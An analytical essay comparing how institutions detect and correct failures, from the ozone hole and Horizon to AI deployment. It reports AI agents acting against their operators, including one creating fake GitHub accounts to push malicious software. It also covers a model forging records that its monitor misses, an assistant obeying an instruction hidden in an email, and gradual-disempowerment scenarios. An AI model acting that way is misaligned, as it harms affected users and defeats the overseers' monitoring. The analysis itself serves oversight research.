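A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* says the satellite's software set aside readings far from what scientists expected, which delayed the discovery of the ozone hole by years. RealClimate (2017), a blog written by climate scientists, calls the story mostly but not quite true. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units (a measure of how much ozone lies overhead), which were outside the sensor's calibrated range. Nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983, so the flag could have hidden the hole for at most two Antarctic springs, or about 20 months. The flag was a sensible precaution against faulty readings until the real values fell below the limit.

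**Attribution.** The British scientists only speculated that CFCs were causing the ozone loss. To test this, NASA flew an aircraft from Chile over Antarctica and found that ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide, a product of CFC breakdown, increased. The decisive data came in on 16 September 1987. By the end of that day, 27 nations had agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for controlling CFCs.

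The Open University says the negotiators agreed before there was evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs. A participant recalls, in an account published by NOAA, that the flights had an immediate impact on the meeting. Early results may have reached the negotiators informally, but the decisive measurements almost certainly came too late to shape the treaty. Attribution still counts as present, because the 1974 theory was good enough for governments to choose a fix that worked. They took a risk in acting on it, because they might have imposed large costs on industry for nothing.

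**Authority.** Each government could regulate its own manufacturers, but none could protect the ozone layer alone. The United Nations had set up a working group on a treaty in 1981, and 20 countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. When the hole became known, the negotiators already had a process for dealing with it. Without it, the two-year gap might have been much longer.

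**Remedy.** Industrialised countries had banned nearly all CFC production by 1996, but the gases already released last for decades. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly 80 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery in the 2070s. Weather made the 2026 hole unusually large, at 10.5 million square miles, but one scientist estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

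The treaty requires a review of the evidence at least every four years, so its members regularly check whether the fix is working. Few of the Dutch organisations that Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed did this well. In 2018, NOAA scientists reported that the concentration of the gas CFC-11 had begun to fall more slowly after 2013 than it should have. Researchers then used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the extra emissions to eastern China (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and NOAA (2021) estimates that global emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, conclude that this probably prevented any substantial delay in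 the ozone layer's recovery.

Detection took most of the time in that episode too, about five years. It may take longer in future, because several of the satellite instruments that track ozone and related gases are due to be retired.

The ozone case lacked detection and authority for about as long as the Great Leap Forward did. It counts as a success mainly because the damage built up slowly, so gaps of two years left time to act, whereas a famine can kill millions in that time.

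### How one loss leads to another

The first component to go missing varied from case to case. It was detection in the Great Leap Forward, attribution in the Horizon and 737 MAX cases, and authority in the Lysenko and Robodebt cases. In the Vioxx and leaded petrol cases, both detection and attribution were missing from the start.

Chinese officials exaggerated harvests because the party was punishing people who didn't. The dates can obscure this cause because leaders lost accurate harvest reports before Mao dismissed Peng, but the punishments had already begun. The party was therefore suppressing knowledge it needed to use its power well. Soviet officials did the same when they closed genetics laboratories, and so did the Australian department when it avoided a court ruling on Robodebt.

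Punishing one employee for reporting a fault can make it much less likely that anyone reports the next one. If ten employees know about a fault and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. If the company dismisses the first person to speak up, and each of the other nine then has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the next fault, the chance that at least one does falls to 17 per cent.

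Facebook also lost attribution and remedy at the same time, but for a mechanical reason, and both recovered once the connection was restored. Fear of reporting, by contrast, can last long after the punishment that caused it.

Losing one of the four things can also cause the loss of a later one. The European Environment Agency writes that people had identified the costs and benefits of early action before Canada's cod fishery collapsed, but little action followed because the evidence was uncertain and the cost was high. The agency adds that fish stocks can take a long time to recover from a crash, if they ever do. The delay in authorising action probably removed the remedy.

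### When one body holds all four

Facebook and CrowdStrike each had nearly everything they needed to correct their failures. Their staff could see the failure, find its cause, order a fix and prepare it, although CrowdStrike needed its customers to repair many computers by hand. Both companies were losing money or reputation every hour, so they had strong reasons to hurry.

The Post Office also came close to holding all four components. It saw the shortfalls, could have demanded Fujitsu's error records, and could have stopped its prosecutions and repaid the money. But the sub-postmasters bore the harm, and the Post Office used its position to defend its mistaken explanation. Holding all four components speeds up correction when the organisation itself suffers from the failure, but can make correction easier to block when others do.

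The four things needed to correct ozone depletion were divided among different groups. Scientists in several countries made the measurements, governments controlled the rules, and manufacturers developed the substitutes. Coordinating them took years, but no single participant could have hidden the problem.

### Hours and decades

In the three technical failures (the Morris worm, Facebook and CrowdStrike), the component missing longest was missing for a median of two days. In the other seven, which were mainly institutional, the median was five years. People struggled with remedy in all three technical failures, though they still had detection and authority. In all seven institutional failures, they still had the means to stop the harm but lacked knowledge or authority.

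A crashed computer is hard to overlook, few people gain from leaving it broken, and engineers can test a repair in minutes. An institutional failure may benefit someone or rest on a belief that people have staked their careers on, and it can take years to show that a policy change has worked.

The European Environment Agency found similarly long gaps between the first credible warning and effective action, usually years or decades and in some cases more than a century. In many of its cases, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted, but it did not reach them early enough or they discounted it. The agency calls this institutional ignorance, as distinct from societal ignorance, in which nobody has the information.

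The 737 MAX is a clear example of institutional ignorance, because Boeing had a test result that the regulator needed. Better communication could have fixed that problem. Before 1974, ignorance about the effect of CFCs on ozone was societal, and only research could fix it. Clair Patterson found the lead contamination while trying to date the Earth, and the British survey found the ozone hole without looking for it. A research programme aimed only at known hazards would probably have missed both.

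### How people regained lost components

| Case | What brought the missing component back | From outside the failing body? |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Party leaders changed course as the famine worsened | No |
| Vioxx | Merck's own placebo trial | Mostly no |
| Horizon | Journalists, then a lawsuit by 555 claimants | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | An independent scientist, then government regulators | Yes |
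| Lysenko | Khrushchev's fall from power | Depends on the body |
| Robodebt | A Federal Court case | Yes |
| 737 MAX | A second crash, then foreign regulators | Mostly yes |
| Morris worm | Programmers at affected universities | No |
| Facebook outage | The company's own engineers | No |
| CrowdStrike | The company's engineers and customers' staff | Partly |

Insiders can sometimes correct a failure without outsiders. Merck withdrew Vioxx because of its own trial, although an external safety board had recommended stopping that trial. The Chinese leadership reversed its own policy, but only after millions of people had died. Insiders corrected the technical failures fastest of all.

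Outsiders mattered most where the people in charge had a reason to leave things as they were. In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. The article helped sub-postmasters who had thought they were alone find one another. The lawsuit that followed brought their case before a judge who, unlike the magazine, had the power to demand Fujitsu's documents and reject the Post Office's account.

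After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US regulator attributed its decision to new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, so it might have grounded the aircraft even if the others had not. But foreign regulators did not have to wait for the US decision, and if the US regulator had been the only one in the world, it could have kept the aircraft flying longer.

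Changes of leadership are harder to classify. Khrushchev's successors came from the same party, so the correction was internal if the party is treated as the failing body, but external if Lysenko's institute is. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme had already ended when a new government took office in 2022 and set up a royal commission, which established how the department had kept the scheme going.

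The outsiders were right in each of these cases, which also makes outsiders look more reliable than they are. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper falsely linking the MMR vaccine to autism. Some parents stopped vaccinating their children, and measles returned. An outside challenge is therefore useful mainly when somebody can check it, as the court did with Horizon.

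### Failures that nobody discovers

This comparison can only include failures that somebody eventually noticed and traced. Suppose 100 failures each permanently remove one of the four components, with 25 failures for each component. Historians will never write about the 50 that removed detection or attribution, because nobody noticed or traced them. The other 50 will be split equally between authority and remedy, so it will look as if failures never permanently remove detection or attribution. For the same reason, every loss of detection or attribution among the ten failures has an end date.

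The recorded durations are probably too short as well. Suppose a certain kind of failure takes between 0 and 40 years to notice, with every delay equally likely, so the average is 20 years. Of the failures that began ten years ago, people have noticed only those with delays under ten years, which average five. Recent failures will therefore seem to be noticed quickly even if detection has not improved.

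Harms that stand out are also more likely to be on record. Doctors kept giving pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages after trials in 1953 showed that it did not work for certain groups. The European Environment Agency reports that regulators banned it only 20 to 30 years later, after researchers found an increase in a rare vaginal cancer among the women's daughters. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common cancer, it might still be in use.

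A harm can stay hidden because nobody looks for it. British officials identified the cattle disease BSE in 1986 and defended their policies by citing a lack of evidence that it spread in certain ways. A favoured explanation of its origin was that cattle had caught a related sheep disease, but experiments to test whether they could catch it did not begin until 1996.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team of auditors finds 20 faults in a company's records, a second team finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so it probably found about a quarter of all faults, which puts the total near 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and it leaves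 out any fault that neither team could recognise.

### What ten cases cannot show

Most of these ten failures are famous because they illustrate the loss of a particular component, so we can infer little about failures in general from how often each component was missing. The division between technical and institutional failures partly reflects how the cases were selected, since engineers remember the Facebook outage because it took away the repair tools.

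The means to stop the harm survived in all seven institutional failures. Even if these seven were a random sample, that result would be compatible with the means having been lost in as many as 35 per cent of such failures. Canada's cod fishery may well be a case where they were lost.

Whoever codes the cases knows how they ended, which makes early warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The flagged satellite readings, for example, look like a clear warning in hindsight, but most readings outside a sensor's range really are errors.

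The comparison has only one success, so it cannot show that losing a component causes a failure to last longer. To show that, researchers would need to code many failures that people corrected quickly, including some in which a component was briefly missing. Most quickly corrected failures never become famous, but safety investigators' files contain thousands of them.

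## Which component AI deployment puts most at risk

Researchers have begun to count the incidents recorded in AI incident files. Their counts help to show which component currently fails most often. Which one would be hardest to regain is a separate question, because a component that fails often may be restored quickly each time, while one that fails only once may never be recovered.

### Fifty-nine agent incidents

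Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a ledger of incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026, all dating from July 2025 to September 2026.

The median time from an agent's first action to the company's public disclosure was 70 days. Detection accounts for only part of that time, which also includes investigating the incident and deciding to publish. Hal Lonas, an executive at the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". The true median is probably longer, because the ledger omits incidents that companies have yet to disclose.

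Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12 per cent. These figures may understate attribution, because they measure what companies published, which may be much less than they knew. A company may have found the faulty setting but kept quiet for fear of lawsuits or copycat attacks. In that case, outsiders such as a hospital running the same model still can't tell whether they have the same fault.

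Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look poorly guarded. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that the incidents those three organisations disclosed in July and August 2026, which are among the best known, all occurred during security evaluations with weakened safeguards or permissive settings. Agents in ordinary use have more safeguards and presumably misbehave less often, but the businesses that run them probably watch them less closely than a laboratory watches its own tests.

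### Incidents in the public databases

A much larger count, *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), covers AI of every kind. It includes all 1,060 complete incidents that contributors had submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public database built mainly from news reports, and sorts people's responses to each one by purpose.

| Purpose | What counted | Share of incidents |
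|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public protest, or a statement by the party responsible, even a denial | 54% |
| Attribution | An investigation or a lawsuit | 47% |
| Remedy | A penalty or compensation | 15% |
| Reform | A redesign, a withdrawal, or a new law or policy | 28% |

These headings match the four components only loosely. The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so the first row doesn't measure how often detection fails. An incident counts under attribution once an inquiry or a lawsuit begins, whether or not anyone finds the cause. Most of what an engineer would call a remedy, such as redesigning or withdrawing a product, appears under reform. The last two rows together show that between 28 and 43 per cent of the incidents led to some remedy in the broad sense, depending on how much the rows overlap. At least 57 per cent led to no remedy that anyone made public.

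The companies could usually have done more, since a company that runs a chatbot can change it or switch it off. AI companies issued statements in 489 cases and changed a design in 109. Regulators led most of the investigations and imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. People who had been harmed could protest or sue, but had almost no part in decisions about redesign or policy. Authority therefore seems to be the main thing missing, because a fix was possible and nobody able to insist on it did so. But some companies may have made repairs without announcing them, and some complaints may not have justified a repair.

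A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the coding and agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of the actions in a test sample. With that many errors, the figure for a rare outcome such as compensation (6 per cent) is rough, though the gap between 47 and 15 per cent is probably real.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies disclose such harms themselves. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe in their filings the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents with these filings and checked whether the company had named the type of risk involved before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

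In half the cases, the company did not name the risk before or after the incident. It named the risk both times in 44 per cent of cases and only afterwards in 5 per cent. Companies reported the incident itself in 1.7 per cent of cases. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

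Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet had never mentioned that type of harm in its filings. A chatbot that abuses its users can cost the company money, while harm to a country's press rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

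Somebody had noticed each of the 1,901 incidents, so these omissions are not failures of detection. They suggest that a company's investors learn of a harm mainly when it may cost them money. Companies left out the risk in 68 per cent of incidents in 2022 and in 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms the figure since the start of 2024 is still 96 per cent. The study excludes companies that do not file with the regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

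### Five kinds of deployment

The binding component, the one whose weakness does most to prevent correction, depends on how people use the AI. The table's entries for each kind of deployment are judgements, because nobody has counted failures by binding component.

| Kind of deployment | Binding component | Next weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Detection | Authority |
| Open-weight models | Remedy | Detection |
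| Agents acting in outside systems | Attribution | Detection |
| Automated decisions by agencies and firms | Authority | Detection |
| AI that builds or monitors other AI | Detection | Attribution |

For hosted models, deployment puts detection most at risk. The developer can look up what its model told a user and replace the model everywhere within about a day, but neither ability helps until someone notices the harm. Users post a grotesque answer online within hours, but no single user could notice a small rise in depression among ten million people. Authority is the next most at risk, because a developer that notices a harm may be earning money from the feature that causes it.

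Copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, so detecting misuse sooner would mostly reveal more harm that the developer can't stop. Most users would be glad to correct an accidental flaw, but it is hard to notice because no single operator is watching for it.

When an agent acts in an outside system such as a website, the site's owner has the traces it left, and the agent's operator has the records that explain them. Each may be unaware of the other. The moderator of the German wiki noticed the agents' messages three months before outsiders identified the source. Detection was the weaker component at the Medicare site, where nobody noticed the intrusion.

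A case at Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much faster a failure can be corrected when the operator notices it first. One of the institute's agents created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to try to get real people to run malicious software. According to Mondaq, the institute told GitHub, which suspended the account and helped remove what the agent had left and warn the affected users. Many organisations that run agents may have no such procedure.

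**Automated decisions by agencies and firms.** People generally know that their benefit has stopped or that a bank has refused them a loan, but they lack the authority to change the rule, and the clerk they speak to may lack it too. Publishing the facts does not give them that authority. New York City requires employers to publish audits of the AI they use in hiring but, as Xiao and colleagues note, does not require them to act on the findings. At Rikers Island, the city's jail, officials kept using a violence-analysis system after the news organisation ProPublica exposed its faults.

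Detection is the next weakest component, because some people never learn that software rejected them. The firms that make such decisions often buy the software, and they are less likely than its suppliers to have put its risks on record. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had named the type of risk beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents where they supplied the AI system, and in 24 per cent of those where they only used it.

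When AI builds or monitors other AI, detection is the component most at risk, because a fault in a monitor removes the warning that should have revealed it. Suppose a developer uses one model to write the training examples for a second, which then monitors a third. If the first model overlooks a certain kind of forged record, the second may learn to overlook it too. If the third model forges such records in 1 run in 10,000, staff who check 1,000 runs at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of drawing one. Even if they spot the forgery, they still have to trace the fault back through two other models, so attribution is the next most at risk.

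### The case for each component

People concerned about military AI make the clearest case that *detection* is the component most at risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink in steps too small for anyone to notice "before human authority has been ceded". If that is right, a failure of detection also leads to a loss of authority.

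Suppose officers reject 20 per cent of a targeting system's recommendations in its first year and 2 per cent in its fifth. The system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The army could find out cheaply by inserting some wrong recommendations into a training exercise and counting how many the officers catch. This kind of detection is at risk mainly because no one is required to run the test.

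The case that *attribution* is most at risk rests on missing records and on interactions between systems. Ezell and colleagues argue that public reports leave out what investigators most need, such as an agent's written reasoning and the pages it visited. Even complete records may not identify a single culprit when several systems interact. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft European guidelines on serious incidents assumed one system and one cause. One of their examples is the pricing software of German petrol stations, where the programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the stations. Another is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated traders reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

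The response to the Flash Crash partly answers them. About five weeks after the crash, the US securities regulator approved automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices moved too fast, more than three months before it published its findings on the cause. A pause works regardless of who started the fall, but it needs a signal as plain as a share price. To stop the petrol stations' software from raising prices, a regulator would first have to work out what the price should have been.

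*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the most worrying argument that *authority* is the component most at risk. It describes a scenario in which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". For example, a minister might go on validly signing every order, but the signature would decide nothing because the ministry had lost the staff who could judge the AI system's advice.

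Authority over AI companies has recently grown. The European Commission can now order a model off the market, a power it gained too late to use in any of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues coded. But such a power is of little use if a regulator is unwilling to exercise it, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

The usual evidence that *remedy* is most at risk comes from Xiao and colleagues, who call the present response to AI harm "a vacuum of justice" and find that penalties and compensation are the rarest of their four kinds of response. This is persuasive evidence of unfairness to victims, but weaker evidence that the means of remedy have been lost, because most of the companies could have paid or repaired the damage and did not. A better argument is that some losses of remedy are permanent. Regulators can gain powers and companies can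 start keeping logs, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That loss is limited to the released model, and people can still build defences against it.

### Losing the leverage behind all four

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might formally keep all four components but lose the ability to use them. It starts from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people for long.

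AI could remove institutions' need for people. If it does most work better and more cheaply, firms and states that insist on using people will lose to competitors that don't. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them. *Position*, a version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which has little incentive to represent its citizens. The same state could use AI to shape its citizens' beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. Each loss of influence makes the next one easier. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its developer, so making individual systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

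In such a world there might still be journalists to notice harm, scientists to trace it, officials with the legal power to act and engineers with the means, but ordinary people would have no way to make them do so. Even Mao's government needed the peasants' grain, which was presumably one reason it eventually changed course, and a government supplied by machines would not have that reason.

The early stages of disempowerment may look ordinary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests that workers will have to compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with AI alone. Those colleagues' work could still win if it reflected human values less well but cost less. The paper describes what it studies in individual conversations as much milder than the more permanent, institution-wide disempowerment that Kulveit and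 colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for including feedback that reinforces the decline but leaving out feedback that would slow it. People argue about what a technology means, form movements, strike and elect different governments, and he thinks serious conflict is likely well before AI reaches its full powers. He does not expect this conflict to be harmless, because fear of advanced AI might itself disrupt society, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank.

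His objection is strong for the early years but weaker later. Resistance depends on leverage, as a strike depends on the employer needing the strikers, and that leverage is supposed to be disappearing.

The British monarchy kept formal power after losing real power, and its history partly supports each side. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, though the power to do so still exists. The Crown lost its real power partly through a civil war, an execution and a deposition. Jedlička would predict such conflict, but fighting did not save the Crown's power.

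*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners will be people. The few dozen leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group. The author guesses, without a calculation, that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

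Most people would find it hard to tell the two outcomes apart. If a hundred people held all the power, they would still have detection, attribution, authority and remedy, but nobody they harmed could use any of them. The Post Office had close to this kind of power over its sub-postmasters, although they could still go to court.

Another argument in the notes is that people can study and respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with help from AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* replies that "gradual" is relative and may mean only a few years. Seven of the ten historical cases were institutional failures, and in those the component missing longest was absent for a median of five years. A five-year decline could therefore be over before a typical institution had corrected an ordinary mistake.

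The disagreement is therefore largely about speed and whether people can still reverse a loss of influence once they see it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as low influence with no realistic means of restoring it. According to *Position*, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a reason to start measuring the process, but it does not make the process likely.

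### AI as an aid to correction

AI can also strengthen the ability to correct failures, and the incident studies are examples. Allmendinger and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 classify 9,001 incidents. At 15 minutes each, one person would have needed about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model agreed with a human coder almost perfectly (0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

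Investigators have the same problem of volume. Suppose a second AI system first reads every alarm from the monitor that raised 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, then discards 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones. Staff then have about 516 alarms to read, of which about 16 are real. That is about 32 alarms for each real case, instead of more than 500. The second system discards about two real cases, but staff might well have missed more than two if they had read all 10,000 alarms.

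Attribution may also become faster. After the German wiki's messages became public, an AI agent found similar traces on other sites within hours. Cisco's *Incident Detail with AI Analysis* describes a commercial product that forms hypotheses about a security incident, tests them against the data and shows its evidence. Cisco's own description doesn't prove that the product works. In published tests, language models have usually failed to find the exact step at which a group of agents went wrong, though those tests used older models.

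Investigating incidents quickly is of limited use if nobody combines the findings. Stanley, in *Incident Agents, Pattern Cards, and the Broken Flow from AI Failures*, observes that analysts in large organisations deal with incidents one at a time, and that little of this work contributes to a wider view. He proposes condensing incidents into "pattern cards" and turning these into tests. If an AI office assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, for example, the card would describe that pattern, and engineers would try variants of it on every new version. Such tests would check whether a fix prevented further incidents, a step that Dutch companies almost always skipped.

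AI does much less for authority. A faster search helps a regulator who can already demand a company's logs, but it doesn't give a wiki moderator the right to see them. AI may help slightly by making complaints easier to file. In the American survey of 1980, 282 of every 1,000 grievances never became claims, and an AI system that drafts a competent complaint in minutes might turn some such grievances into claims. It would also draft unjustified complaints, and the offices that receive them might respond by reading all complaints less carefully.

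If the AI that reads the logs shares a blind spot with the AI that wrote them, adding more readers of the same kind will not help. An organisation that dismisses its human investigators because the software is cheaper may lose the people who could look for the blind spot before it discovers the problem. The gain from using AI to read logs is most secure where people can check a sample of the work, as they did in both incident studies.

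### Two rankings

| Rank | Fails most often now | Hardest to regain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Authority |
| 2 | Authority | Remedy |
| 3 | Attribution | Detection |
| 4 | Remedy | Attribution |

Detection ranks first in the left-hand column because OpenAI and Anthropic found several incidents in 2026 only by searching old records, even though they can read their own agents' logs. Companies that haven't searched probably have undetected incidents too, but the counts can't confirm this because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. The order of the next two components is also uncertain. Authority ranks second because so many known incidents ended with a statement and no repair, although the company could have made the repair. For agents alone, attribution would probably rank second.

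Better records would lower attribution's ranking in that column. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for participants to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. The plan would do less for detection, since a company can report only what it has noticed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant incidents. Such a board would also improve authority if it could compel evidence. Disclosure may also change behaviour directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at American mines after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Detection would no longer rank as the component most at risk if thorough searches of old records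 stopped turning up incidents that nobody had noticed.

The right-hand column relies more on argument than on data. Authority ranks first there because people who have lost it can't order its return, and whoever holds it can block the other three components, as Soviet officials did when they closed genetics laboratories. Authority still ranks first even though the longest gaps in the historical cases were in attribution (50 years for leaded petrol and 20 for Horizon). In both cases, the organisations at fault controlled much of the evidence, and attribution came back once independent people could examine the question.

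Remedy ranks second because losing it can be permanent but usually affects only one model. It would rank first if a single copy of a released or escaped model could do catastrophic damage, because recalling nearly all the copies would then not be enough. Detection ranks third. It becomes harder to regain as AI spreads and comparison groups disappear, but developers could recreate a comparison group by withdrawing a feature from randomly chosen users, as long as those users can still manage without it. Attribution ranks last because an operator can start keeping better logs at any time. It would rank higher if investigators could no longer understand what models write about their own reasoning.

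Authority would belong in the right-hand column if a regulator ordered a widely used model off the market and the provider and its customers complied.
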